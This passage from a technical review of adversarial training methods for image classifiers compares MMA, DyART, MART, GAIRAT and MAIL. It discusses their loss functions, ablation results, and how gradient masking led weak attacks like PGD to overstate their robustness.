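MMA is now nine points behind standard adversarial training at 8/255, and its advantage at larger budgets is gone. MMA also trailed standard training, 38.6% to 46.3%, when the network used different normalisation layers. Some of the gap may come from the training recipe, which had not been used with MMA before and included weight averaging and early stopping on PGD accuracy. Weak attacks in the original tests may explain another part. Ding and colleagues had checked for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack and found nothing new, but they tested only 100 images. The gap between direct and transferred attacks was a warning sign, because PGD on the network itself was missing adversarial examples.

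MMA's choice of training points may also contribute. If an image has a margin of 2/255, standard adversarial training perturbs it by the full 8/255, producing a badly misclassified copy with a large gradient. MMA stops at the boundary, where the true class still has a probability of one half, so the gradient is smaller for the images that fail the test at 8/255.

### How the boundary moves during training

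Xu and colleagues start from the observation that one weight update can move the boundary away from some images and towards others. They define the speed of the boundary relative to an image as the rate at which its margin changes during training. The formula for the margin gradient gives this speed directly, once the direction of the weight update is known:

$$s = \frac{d}{dt}\,d(x,y) = \nabla_\theta\, d(x,y) \cdot \frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

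A negative speed means that the image is becoming easier to attack. The experiment measured speed in two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and no robustness, the other with adversarial training and 42% accuracy under PGD-20. Each network took a single step of standard adversarial training on one batch, and 100 iterations of FAB, the minimum-distance attack from AutoAttack, located the boundary points. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the images with a margin below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the update used those same images.

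Their remedy is Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which applies a cost function to the margin of each correctly classified image:

$$L_{\mathrm{DyART}} = -\log p_y + \lambda\, h(d), \qquad h(d) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha d} & \text{if } d < r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty decreases as the margin grows, and it decreases fastest when the margin is small. Shrinking a wide margin therefore adds less to the loss than shrinking a narrow one by the same amount. The threshold $r_0$ serves the same purpose as MMA's cap. Misclassified images contribute only the clean cross-entropy to the loss.

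DyART also differs from MMA in keeping the factor $\kappa$, so that the update follows the gradient of the margin, and in finding boundary points with an adapted form of FAB instead of PGD and bisection. Ordinary FAB needs one backward pass per class at every iteration, which is too slow for training, so DyART, like MMA, uses a soft boundary, which needs only one pass. It multiplies the logits by 5 inside the smooth maximum and divides the result by 5. For ten classes, this limits the true class's lead on the soft boundary to 0.44 logits, compared with 2.2 in MMA, so the soft boundary follows the real one more closely. Because the method needs correctly classified images, training begins with a burn-in of ten epochs on clean data.

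In the single-step test on the ordinarily trained network, DyART reduced the share of shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3% among images with margins below 4/255. After full training, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 1.5 points higher than that of standard adversarial training, with the same clean accuracy. It beat TRADES by 0.4 points at 8/255 and by 2.6 points in clean accuracy, but TRADES was better at 12/255 and 16/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART beat TRADES by 3.0 points in clean accuracy and 1.3 points in robust accuracy at 8/255.

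The experiments give little support to the idea that prioritising small margins produces this robustness. With the main CIFAR-10 setting of $\alpha = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$, the weight $e^{-\alpha d}$ on an image's margin gradient falls only from 1 at a margin of zero to 0.83 at the threshold, so it is nearly uniform. Xu and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ on a network with different normalisation layers, keeping $r_0 = 16/255$ and $\lambda = 400$. At $\alpha = 0$, taken as a limit, every margin below the threshold has the same weight. The figures are percentages under AutoAttack.

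| Training | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyART, $\alpha = 0$ | 83.85 | 49.65 | 17.76 |
| DyART, $\alpha = 5$ | 85.05 | 49.60 | 17.06 |
| DyART, $\alpha = 8$ | 85.64 | 50.03 | 16.55 |
| MMA | 85.52 | 38.61 | 9.95 |

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 adds 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.4 points at 8/255, and lowers accuracy at 16/255. A higher $\alpha$ also reduces the total weight of the margin term, which could explain the same pattern. Even without any priority, DyART is 11 points ahead of MMA at 8/255, so most of its advantage must come from something else, such as the factor $\kappa$, the more accurate soft boundary, the lower cap or the burn-in. (Other methods keep a fixed budget and give more weight to images with small estimated margins, as "Reweighting examples by their distance to the boundary" explains.)

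### Which components produce the robustness

*Does simple trump complex?*, a component study from North-West University in South Africa, compares DyART with a simpler margin loss that Elsayed and colleagues published in 2018. The simpler method never searches for the boundary. It treats the network as linear around the clean image and divides the output margin by its slope:

$$\hat d(x,y) = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

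where $j$ is the highest-scoring wrong class. An output margin of 1 with a slope of 0.2 per pixel level gives an estimate of 5 levels. The loss penalises estimates below a chosen minimum, and training treats the denominator as a constant to avoid computing second derivatives.

The researchers added parts of DyART to this loss and trained VGG-16, an older and smaller network, on CIFAR-10. The table shows the model of each variant with the best accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks. The budget is 8/255, and the figures are percentages.

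| Variant | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin loss | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear margin estimate | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda = 25$ | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, $\lambda = 1000$ | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| FAB in place of the linear estimate | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
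| FAB with soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| Full DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The researchers conclude that the burn-in and the exponential cost improve robustness, that a more accurate margin estimate does not necessarily help, and that an accurate margin gradient helps a great deal. The AutoAttack results contradict their case for the burn-in and the exponential cost. The variant with 49.26% accuracy under APGD keeps almost none under the full AutoAttack ensemble, a clear case of gradient masking. The gains in the middle column therefore mostly reflect how difficult each variant makes it for one attack to find adversarial examples.

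The constant denominator is a likely explanation. If training doesn't account for changes in the slope, it can lower the loss just by enlarging all the logits, and large logits mask the gradient that APGD on cross-entropy follows. A heavier weight on the margin term would make this worse, which is consistent with the variant with $\lambda = 1000$ having the largest gap between the two attacks.

The conclusion about the margin gradient is more plausible, since full DyART is the only method in the table that withstands AutoAttack. But no variant has the burn-in, the exponential cost, FAB and the soft boundary without the margin gradient, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The gradient also isn't sufficient by itself, since a second DyART model, selected for clean accuracy, reached 84.89% on clean images and 18.77% under APGD but only 0.01% under AutoAttack. The study includes no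 network trained with standard adversarial training, so it's unclear whether DyART's 33.24% is a good result for VGG-16.

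## MART, extra weight on misclassified examples

MMA trains on the clean version of any image the network misclassifies, without attacking it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, found evidence that skipping the attack on these images can greatly reduce robustness. Their method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), attacks every training image with the full budget and adds a divergence penalty, weighted most heavily on images whose true class gets a low probability even without an attack.

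MART starts from a gap in the definition of an adversarial example. The term usually refers to a perturbed copy of an image that the network misclassifies, even though it classifies the original correctly. The term has no clear meaning for an image that the network already misclassifies, yet standard adversarial training and TRADES attack such images like any others.

### An experiment with two subsets

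Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, using PGD-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They took the other 13%, about 6,500 images, as the misclassified subset and chose an equal number of correctly classified images for comparison. They then retrained the network several times, each time changing only how they treated one subset, and measured robust accuracy on the test set under PGD-20.

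| Change during retraining | Applied to misclassified subset | Applied to correctly classified subset |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Large fall | Slight fall |
| FGSM in place of PGD-10 | Almost no change | Some fall |
| KL penalty added to the loss | Clear gain | Smaller gain |

Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed seriously hurt robustness, but perturbing them with a single FGSM step was enough to avoid this. Wang and colleagues conclude that the precision of the attack hardly matters for these images, while the loss used in the weight update matters a great deal.

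The two subsets are equal in size, but the comparison is not entirely even, because the misclassified subset holds every image that the first network got wrong, while the other holds only about 15% of those it got right. Leaving the misclassified subset unperturbed therefore means that training attacks hardly any difficult images, whereas leaving the other subset unperturbed still exposes plenty of similar images to attack. The experiment also can't show whether the error itself matters or just closeness to the decision boundary. Testing a subset of images that the network only just got right would have helped to distinguish the two.

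### From indicator functions to a risk

The experiment suggested a penalty aimed at misclassified images, which Wang and colleagues derive by counting errors with indicator functions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $F(x)$ is the predicted class, and $x'$ is a copy of $x$ within the budget that the network gets wrong, if one exists.

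1. Start from the robust error, which counts an image whenever $F(x') \ne y$.
2. For a misclassified image, add a second count if $F(x) \ne F(x')$, meaning that the attack changes the prediction. The network can't classify this image even without an attack, so demanding a correct answer under attack may be too hard, and the extra count at least rewards a stable output.
3. For a correctly classified image, add nothing. Here $F(x) = y$, so the second condition would only repeat the first.
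4. Combine the two cases by multiplying the extra count by $\mathbb{1}[F(x) \ne y]$.

The average over $n$ training images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \Big( \mathbb{1}[F(x') \ne y] + \mathbb{1}[F(x) \ne F(x')]\cdot\mathbb{1}[F(x) \ne y] \Big)$$

In terms of error counts, this is very close to the TRADES bound, which adds natural errors to changes of prediction. When the network gets $x'$ wrong but the clean image right, both formulas count one error. When it gets both wrong, each formula counts one error, plus another if the attack has changed one wrong answer to another. The formulas differ only when a perturbation corrects a wrong answer. TRADES counts that as a change of prediction, whereas the MART attack searches for errors and so wouldn't select that perturbation. With two classes there is no second wrong answer, so the extra count in MART is always zero. Most of the practical difference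 between the two methods must therefore come from the differentiable losses that replace the counts.

### The loss

Each indicator gets its own surrogate:

- The boosted cross-entropy, described below, replaces $\mathbb{1}[F(x') \ne y]$.
- $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ replaces $\mathbb{1}[F(x) \ne F(x')]$, as in TRADES.
- $1 - p_y$ replaces $\mathbb{1}[F(x) \ne y]$.

The full loss for one image is

$$L_{\mathrm{MART}} = -\log q_y - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} q_k\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,(1 - p_y)$$

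The first two terms make up the boosted cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues abbreviate as BCE, although those letters usually stand for binary cross-entropy. The second term is a margin term because it penalises the strongest wrong class, and the third is a divergence penalty, so MART belongs to both families of losses.

Like standard adversarial training, MART finds the perturbed image with ten steps of PGD on ordinary cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues also tried searching for the image that gives the largest divergence, as TRADES does, and saw no benefit.

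#### The margin term

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. If that probability is 0.4, cross-entropy is the same whether one other class has the remaining 0.6, so that the example is misclassified, or nine other classes share it equally and the prediction is correct. The margin term, however, is 0.92 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

The derivatives below show how this affects training for the perturbed image with logits 1, 1.5 and 0, where the first class is the true one. A negative derivative means that a gradient descent step raises that logit.

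| Loss on the perturbed image | True class | Strongest wrong class | Remaining class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.67 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Boosted cross-entropy | −1.07 | 1.09 | −0.03 |

The margin term always doubles the downward push on the logit of the strongest wrong class. It weakens the push on the other wrong classes, and once the strongest one's probability exceeds one half, it reverses that push, so their logits rise. With only two classes, the margin term equals the cross-entropy, so adding it doubles the loss.

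Wang and colleagues justify the boost by citing Mądry and colleagues' observation that robust classification needs a more complicated decision boundary, and hence a stronger classifier. They describe the boost as a simple choice that worked well and add that other boosted losses might work too.

#### The weighted penalty

MMA uses a hard decision for each image, which training cannot optimise. MART replaces it with the soft weight $1 - p_y$, which changes smoothly with the network's output. With $\lambda = 5$, the total weight on the divergence is 4.5 when $p_y$ is 0.1 and 0.5 when $p_y$ is 0.9. In TRADES with $\beta = 6$, the weight is 6 in both cases.

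The weight measures low confidence in the true class, not misclassification itself. With ten classes, an image can be correctly classified with a true-class probability of only 0.3, which gives it a weight of 0.7. The weight also partly substitutes for a classification loss on clean images, which MART otherwise lacks. Training can lower the penalty by raising $p_y$, the clean image's true-class probability, but only when $p$ and $q$ differ.

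The penalty is heaviest where the clean prediction is least reliable. Dong and colleagues object to exactly this kind of matching between misclassified images. MART is less exposed to the objection than TRADES is, because its boosted cross-entropy also pulls the perturbed output towards the label. Take two classes, with $p_y = 0.4$ held fixed and $\lambda = 5$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the perturbed logit of the true class is

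$$2(q_y - 1) + 5(1 - 0.4)(q_y - 0.4)$$

It is zero at $q_y = 0.64$, on the correct side of the boundary, whereas the TRADES penalty would hold the perturbed output at 0.4. For a badly misclassified image with $p_y = 0.1$, however, the balance point is 0.38, so the penalty keeps the perturbed output on the wrong side until the clean prediction improves.

### Ablations

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and $\lambda = 6$. Removing the weight $1 - p_y$, the divergence, or both lowered robust accuracy substantially. The weight helped throughout training, while the divergence mainly reduced overfitting after epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered robustness throughout training. Computing the boosted cross-entropy on clean images instead of perturbed ones led to severe overfitting late in training.

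In the test without the weight, dropping $1 - p_y$ while keeping $\lambda$ at 6 also makes the penalty heavier on every image, and several times heavier on those that the network classifies confidently. Some of the damage may therefore come from too strong a penalty overall rather than from losing the weighting. A fair test would require retuning $\lambda$ for the unweighted version.

Another test in the MART paper applied the weighted penalty to a random 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and robustness rose steadily with the share. This shows that the penalty is useful. The result is presented in the paper as confirmation that it helps to distinguish misclassified images from correct ones, but the test doesn't show this, because the images were selected without regard to whether they were misclassified.

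MART was more robust than TRADES at every value of $\lambda$ tested from 0.5 to 50, and its robustness changed less across that range. The weight probably accounts for some of this stability, since it keeps the penalty small on images the model classifies correctly with high confidence, even when $\lambda$ is large.

### Original results

For the main comparison on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 and trained ResNet-18 with each method. The CW column is for a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that runs PGD on the difference between the highest wrong-class logit and the true-class logit, instead of on cross-entropy. All figures are percentages at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

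| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.44 | 61.89 | 47.55 | 45.98 |
| MMA | 84.76 | 62.08 | 48.33 | 45.77 |
| TRADES | 82.90 | 62.82 | 50.25 | 48.29 |
| MART | 83.07 | 65.65 | 55.57 | 54.87 |

MART was 5.3 points more accurate than TRADES under PGD-20 and 6.6 points more accurate under CW, with about the same clean accuracy. These are large gains for a change of loss, but the baselines were not at their strongest. TRADES ran with $\beta = 4$ instead of the usual 6, and MMA ran with a cap of 12/255. In tests by Ding and colleagues, MMA with that cap was nearly four points less robust at this budget than with a cap of 32/255. On MNIST, MART had 96.5% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 94.6% for standard training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller there because the network misclassifies fewer training images.

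The differences were smaller on the larger network, WRN-34-10. The next table shows the highest accuracy at any checkpoint ("best") and the accuracy at the end of training ("last").

| Training | Clean | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | CW, best | CW, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 | 50.73 | 48.47 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 | 51.98 | 51.12 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 | 54.58 | 54.53 |

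MART led TRADES under PGD-20 by 4.2 points at the last checkpoint, the figure that Wang and colleagues emphasise, and by 2.2 points at the best checkpoint. From the best checkpoint to the last, MART lost 1.2 points, TRADES 3.2 and standard training 3.4. About half of MART's final lead therefore comes from slower robust overfitting, which early stopping can also limit.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) supports this reading. It compares several methods' robust accuracy on training and test images, using a variant of ResNet-18. MART had a smaller gap between the two than standard adversarial training, and its loss rose less when the experimenters moved the weights in random directions. Standard adversarial training with early stopping had the smallest gap, though not the highest test accuracy.

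Wang and colleagues also added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training set, using labels predicted by an ordinary classifier. On WRN-28-10, MART's accuracy under PGD-20 was 65.04%, compared with 63.10% for RST, a method by Carmon and colleagues that applies the TRADES loss to the same kind of data. MART's clean accuracy was 86.30%, 3.4 points lower than RST's.

### Stronger attacks

Gowal and colleagues found that MART tends to produce moderate gradient masking against weak attacks such as PGD-20. Their most extreme case was the large network mentioned earlier, a WRN-70-16 whose accuracy fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. That set had three parts:

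- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, also with 5 restarts of 100 steps.
- MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn and climbs the difference between its logit and the true one, with 10 restarts of 200 steps.

The fall of more than ten points is larger than any advantage over standard adversarial training or TRADES that Wang and colleagues reported under PGD or CW. It comes from one unusual network, so it doesn't show how large the error usually is. When Gowal and colleagues trained smaller networks the same way with each loss, MART did not consistently beat standard adversarial training ("Comparisons with the training recipe held fixed").

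In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested MART alongside 16 other defences. Ma and his co-author Bailey had also worked on MART. The networks are all wide residual networks, but not necessarily the same size. PGD and CW ran for 100 steps, and the figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | PGD | CW | MultiTargeted | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with early stopping | 85.52 | 55.80 | 55.80 | 52.42 | 52.34 |
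| TRADES | 84.92 | 54.98 | 55.07 | 52.61 | 52.54 |
| MART | 83.62 | 55.84 | 56.09 | 51.00 | 50.94 |

MART is marginally the most robust of the three under PGD but the least robust under AutoAttack, where it trails TRADES by 1.6 points. It also has the lowest clean accuracy. PGD overestimated MART's robustness by 4.9 points, compared with 3.5 for early-stopped standard training and 2.4 for TRADES.

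MART also lost its lead over RST when both used unlabelled images, going from 1.9 points ahead under PGD-20 to more than two points behind under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured 59.53% for the RST network under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues report that one of their networks, trained without extra data, reached 57.20% and outperformed the MART network trained with extra data.

### Why the checks for gradient masking found nothing

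Wang and colleagues had checked for gradient masking and reported no sign of it. MART passed three of the standard checks:

- PGD-20 lowered accuracy further than one-step FGSM did, to 55.57% compared with 65.65%.
- Adversarial images made with PGD-20 on a separately trained ResNet-50 lowered accuracy far less than a direct attack, to 82.70%.
- SPSA, which needs no access to the gradient and estimates it by comparing the loss at random nearby points, lowered accuracy no further than PGD did.

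Each check tests whether another attack beats PGD, so it can reveal a problem with PGD only if the other attack is strong enough. Both alternatives were weak. The transferred images lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points from its clean value of 83.07%, so PGD could have found fewer than half as many adversarial examples as it did and still passed that comparison. FGSM is also weak because it takes one step along the same kind of gradient that PGD follows for twenty steps.

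SPSA is a less independent test than it looks, because it avoids only the exact gradient and still climbs a chosen loss. If that loss rises in an unhelpful direction, SPSA will follow it. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with other defences, using four networks whose robustness PGD greatly overestimated. They ran all five standard checks, including SPSA, random sampling and an unlimited budget, and found no clear sign of masking. When they changed the loss that SPSA climbs on three of the networks, its success rate rose by 11 to 17 points.

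They explain that the gradient exists but can be unbalanced. The loss behind the CW attack is the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, so its gradient is the sum of one part from each. In their one-dimensional toy example, the attacker may move the input by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true logit steeply and the wrong logit slightly, so the loss rises and the attack ends at +2, where the answer is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2, in the direction that raises the wrong logit. The gradient isn't blocked, so tests for a blocked gradient don't detect the problem. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) also notes that defences that pass the standard checks may still suffer from masking.

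Unbalanced gradients are a less certain explanation for the MART result. Ma and colleagues classed a defence as susceptible if their new attack, which first increases the two parts of the loss separately, left its accuracy more than two points lower than the best existing single attack did. For MART the difference was 1.4 points. MART scored higher on their measure of imbalance than two of the susceptible networks, but they warn that this measure doesn't predict how far robustness has been overestimated.

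The margin term is a plausible cause. For a given probability of the true class, it is smallest when the wrong classes share the rest equally. Label smoothing also encourages equal probabilities for the wrong classes, and Ma and colleagues found that it produces unbalanced gradients. Adding strong label smoothing to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.3% to 51.2%, while accuracy under their own attack barely changed (44.7% and 44.5%). If several wrong classes have similar scores, an attack that always targets the highest-scoring one may choose a class whose score it can't raise above that of the true class. MART's accuracy fits this account, since it was 5.1 points lower under MultiTargeted than under CW, compared with 2.5 points for TRADES.

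Gowal and colleagues saw a related effect when they used the CW loss in the inner search of standard adversarial training. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 54.7% under a 40-step attack but fell from 50.8% to 48.8% under their strongest attacks. MART uses its margin term only in the weight update, so this result doesn't carry over directly. A direct test would be to train MART with ordinary cross-entropy instead of boosted cross-entropy and compare the two versions under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues trained that variant but measured it only with PGD-20, so some of the robustness that the margin term appeared to add may have been masking.

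## Reweighting examples by their distance to the boundary

MART varies the strength of its divergence penalty from image to image but applies the same classification loss to all of them. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) instead multiplies each image's classification loss by a weight that is large for images close to the decision boundary and almost zero for images far from it. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reported a gain of nearly six points over standard adversarial training under PGD-20. Under stronger attacks, however, GAIRAT networks were less robust than networks trained with standard adversarial training.

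### Limited capacity and the step count

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that a network should use its limited capacity on images that an attacker can easily flip. A ResNet-18 has more than enough parameters to fit every clean image in the CIFAR-10 training set, but under standard adversarial training at 8/255, neither it nor larger networks came close to zero error on the perturbed training images within 100 epochs. At 16/255, ResNet-18 could barely fit even the clean images. Their explanation is that the network has to keep its prediction constant over a whole neighbourhood of each image, which takes far more capacity than fitting single points.

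Cross-entropy already gives hard images larger gradients, but "Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" argues that this is not enough. The paper describes a "blocking effect": training on the perturbations with the highest loss teaches the network to prevent high losses, so the size of the loss becomes a poor guide to which images matter.

GAIRAT therefore needs a separate estimate of each image's distance to the boundary, and it gets one from the PGD search that training runs anyway. Let $K$ be the number of PGD steps, usually 10, and $k$ the number of steps that PGD needs to make the network wrong. An image that the network misclassifies without an attack has $k = 0$, and an image that PGD never flips has $k = K$. The weight is

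$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2k/K)\big)}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ shifts the curve. A very large $\lambda$ gives every image the same weight, as in standard adversarial training. With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, the weights are:

| Steps needed, $k$ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

A misclassified image thus has about 22,000 times the weight of an image that PGD never flips. MART's soft weight falls much more gradually.

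GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum over the batch:

$$L_{\mathrm{GAIRAT}} = -\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\,\log q_{i,y_i}$$

where $q_{i,y_i}$ is the probability of the true class on the perturbed copy of image $i$. The normalisation keeps the overall scale of the loss constant. If the network misclassifies a fifth of the images in a batch and PGD flips none of the others, each misclassified image counts five times as much as in standard training, and the others hardly count at all.

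Early in training the boundary is still inaccurate, so distances to it are not very informative. All weights therefore stay at 1 during a burn-in period, which usually lasts until the first cut in the learning rate. A shorter burn-in raised accuracy under PGD and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the weight function as a heuristic and do not settle which function is best.

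### Original results

The main experiment trained WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. PGD+ is a stronger attack that runs 40 steps from each of five random starts. The figures are median percentages over five runs.

| Training | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Best | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| GAIRAT | Best | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| Standard | Last | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
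| GAIRAT | Last | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |

GAIRAT gained about six points under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint and seven at the last, and lost little more than one point of clean accuracy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also present it as a remedy for robust overfitting. When the learning rate drops, the number of images PGD can't flip rises sharply, and they argue that these safe images then dominate the average loss. The table only partly supports GAIRAT as a remedy. From the best checkpoint to the last, GAIRAT lost 4.1 points under PGD-20 and standard training lost 5.2, but under PGD+ they lost nearly the same amount, 5.3 and 5.2 points.

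A weighted version of TRADES did even better under PGD-20, with 63.32% accuracy on WRN-34-10 compared with 56.43% for plain TRADES. Under PGD+, a modestly stronger attack, its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4, which was an early sign of gradient masking.

There was another sign in the appendix, which reports that the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack reduced accuracy to around 40%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the attack used in training and the one used in testing. They also list an AutoAttack accuracy of 59.64%, but for a different method, which uses 500,000 extra images and the loss

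$$-\log p_y + \beta\big\{w\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{PGD}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{CW}}\big\}$$

where each KL term compares the clean output with the output on a PGD or CW perturbation. The two weights add up to one, so every image keeps its full penalty and only the choice of attack depends on $w$. The result was 0.11 points above that of RST, which uses the same extra images without weights.

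### The logit-scaling test

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, tested GAIRAT with a slightly modified PGD attack that multiplies the logits by a constant before the softmax, but only when computing the attack's gradient. They tried scales from 0.01 to 100. The table compares scales 1 and 10 on CIFAR-10, with figures in percentages. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) is a variant that stops the PGD search soon after the network makes a mistake.

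| Training | PGD-20, scale 1 | PGD-20, scale 10 | PGD+, scale 1 | PGD+, scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

At scale 10, the attack on GAIRAT becomes ten points stronger, while the attacks on the other two networks become weaker. GAIRAT's lowest figure is also below that of standard training.

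The scale-1 figures in the table come from the original papers, but the GAIRAT figures at scale 10 come from a network that Hitaj and colleagues retrained with the published code, so the size of the drop is approximate. The pattern is more certain, because across the full range of scales the attack on GAIRAT was strongest at 10 and the attacks on the others were strongest at 1. Running PGD for 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so the usual remedy of adding steps would not have revealed the problem.

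Hitaj and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) did in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*. On ResNet-18, GAIRAT's accuracy was 33.35%, compared with 44.90% for standard adversarial training. On WRN-32-10, the figures were 40.30% and 48.46%. Several of the researchers who developed GAIRAT also worked on this paper, so a hostile or careless reimplementation is unlikely to explain the low figures.

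### Why weighting cross-entropy can mask gradients

Masking through vanishing gradients, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues analyse, comes from large logits. GAIRAT seems to have the opposite problem, with differences between logits that are too small. The probabilities add up to one, so the gradient that PGD follows can also take this form:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} q_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

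Each term points in the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true class, weighted by $q_i$. An attacker needs only one wrong class to overtake the true one. If the probabilities are nearly equal, the sum mixes the directions for all the wrong classes, and the step may be a poor way to reach any of them.

Suppose there are ten classes, with a logit of 1 for the true class, 0.8 for the strongest wrong class and 0.5 for each of the other eight. The strongest wrong class has only 14% of the total weight in the sum. Multiplying the logits by ten raises its share to 72%, so PGD mostly follows the direction most likely to succeed. On a network with wide margins, the same multiplication shrinks all the coefficients towards zero and weakens the attack, as it did for standard training and FAT.

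The effect is more likely to come from a change in the gradient's direction than from restoring a gradient that had become too weak, which is how Hitaj and colleagues describe it. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does no harm unless rounding errors corrupt it. Results for the CW attack support this explanation. CW targets only the strongest wrong class, so rescaling doesn't change the direction of its gradient. In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues on ResNet-18, GAIRAT had 54.81% accuracy under PGD-100 but 39.86% under CW. For standard adversarial training, CW was the weaker attack, with 51.61% accuracy compared with 48.91% under PGD-100.

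The weighting probably keeps the logits close together. Once PGD fails to make the model misclassify an image, the image's weight falls almost to zero, and the loss hardly widens its margin any further. Updates for other images can then shrink the margin until PGD succeeds again and the weight rises. Training would thus hold many images on the correct side of the boundary but close to it.

In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) plotted the output margins, in logits, of perturbed CIFAR-10 training images. Standard adversarial training produced two peaks, one for easy images with wide margins and another for hard images with margins near zero. GAIRAT and similar reweighting methods produced a single sharp peak near zero. They had narrowed the margins of the easy images without widening those of the hard ones.

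Narrow output margins don't prove that a network is easy to attack, because a network can have small logits that also change slowly with the input. Kanai and colleagues therefore compare the margin with the slope. If $L_i$ is the fastest rate at which the logit $z_i$ can change per unit of perturbation, no attack within the budget can succeed when the clean image's margin satisfies

$$m(x, y) \ge \epsilon\,\big(L_y + \max_i L_i\big)$$

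Nobody can easily compute these rates for a large network, so they replaced them with the size of each logit's gradient at the image itself. The result is an estimate, not a guarantee. By this measure, most of the methods that prioritise hard images left more images at risk than standard adversarial training did. The weighting therefore has two separate effects. It makes PGD overestimate robustness, and it lowers the real robustness as well. (Margin losses in the inner search can also cause masking, as "Comparisons with the training recipe held fixed" describes.)

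### MAIL, a continuous margin in place of the step count

Wang, Liu and colleagues attributed GAIRAT's weakness to its use of the step count, which has only eleven possible values when PGD runs for ten steps and depends on the path PGD takes. In one of their examples, PGD stalled after 14 steps and had still not succeeded after 50, so GAIRAT would have classed the image as one of the safest. The image was in fact vulnerable, since a version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded within 15 steps.

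Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), measures closeness by the output margin in probabilities:

$$\mathrm{PM} = q_y - \max_{i \neq y} q_i, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - b)}}$$

$\gamma$ sets how steeply the weight falls as the margin grows, and $b$ is the margin at which the weight is one half. As in GAIRAT, the weights are normalised to an average of 1 after a burn-in period. For the perturbed image with probabilities 0.331, 0.547 and 0.122, the margin is −0.216.

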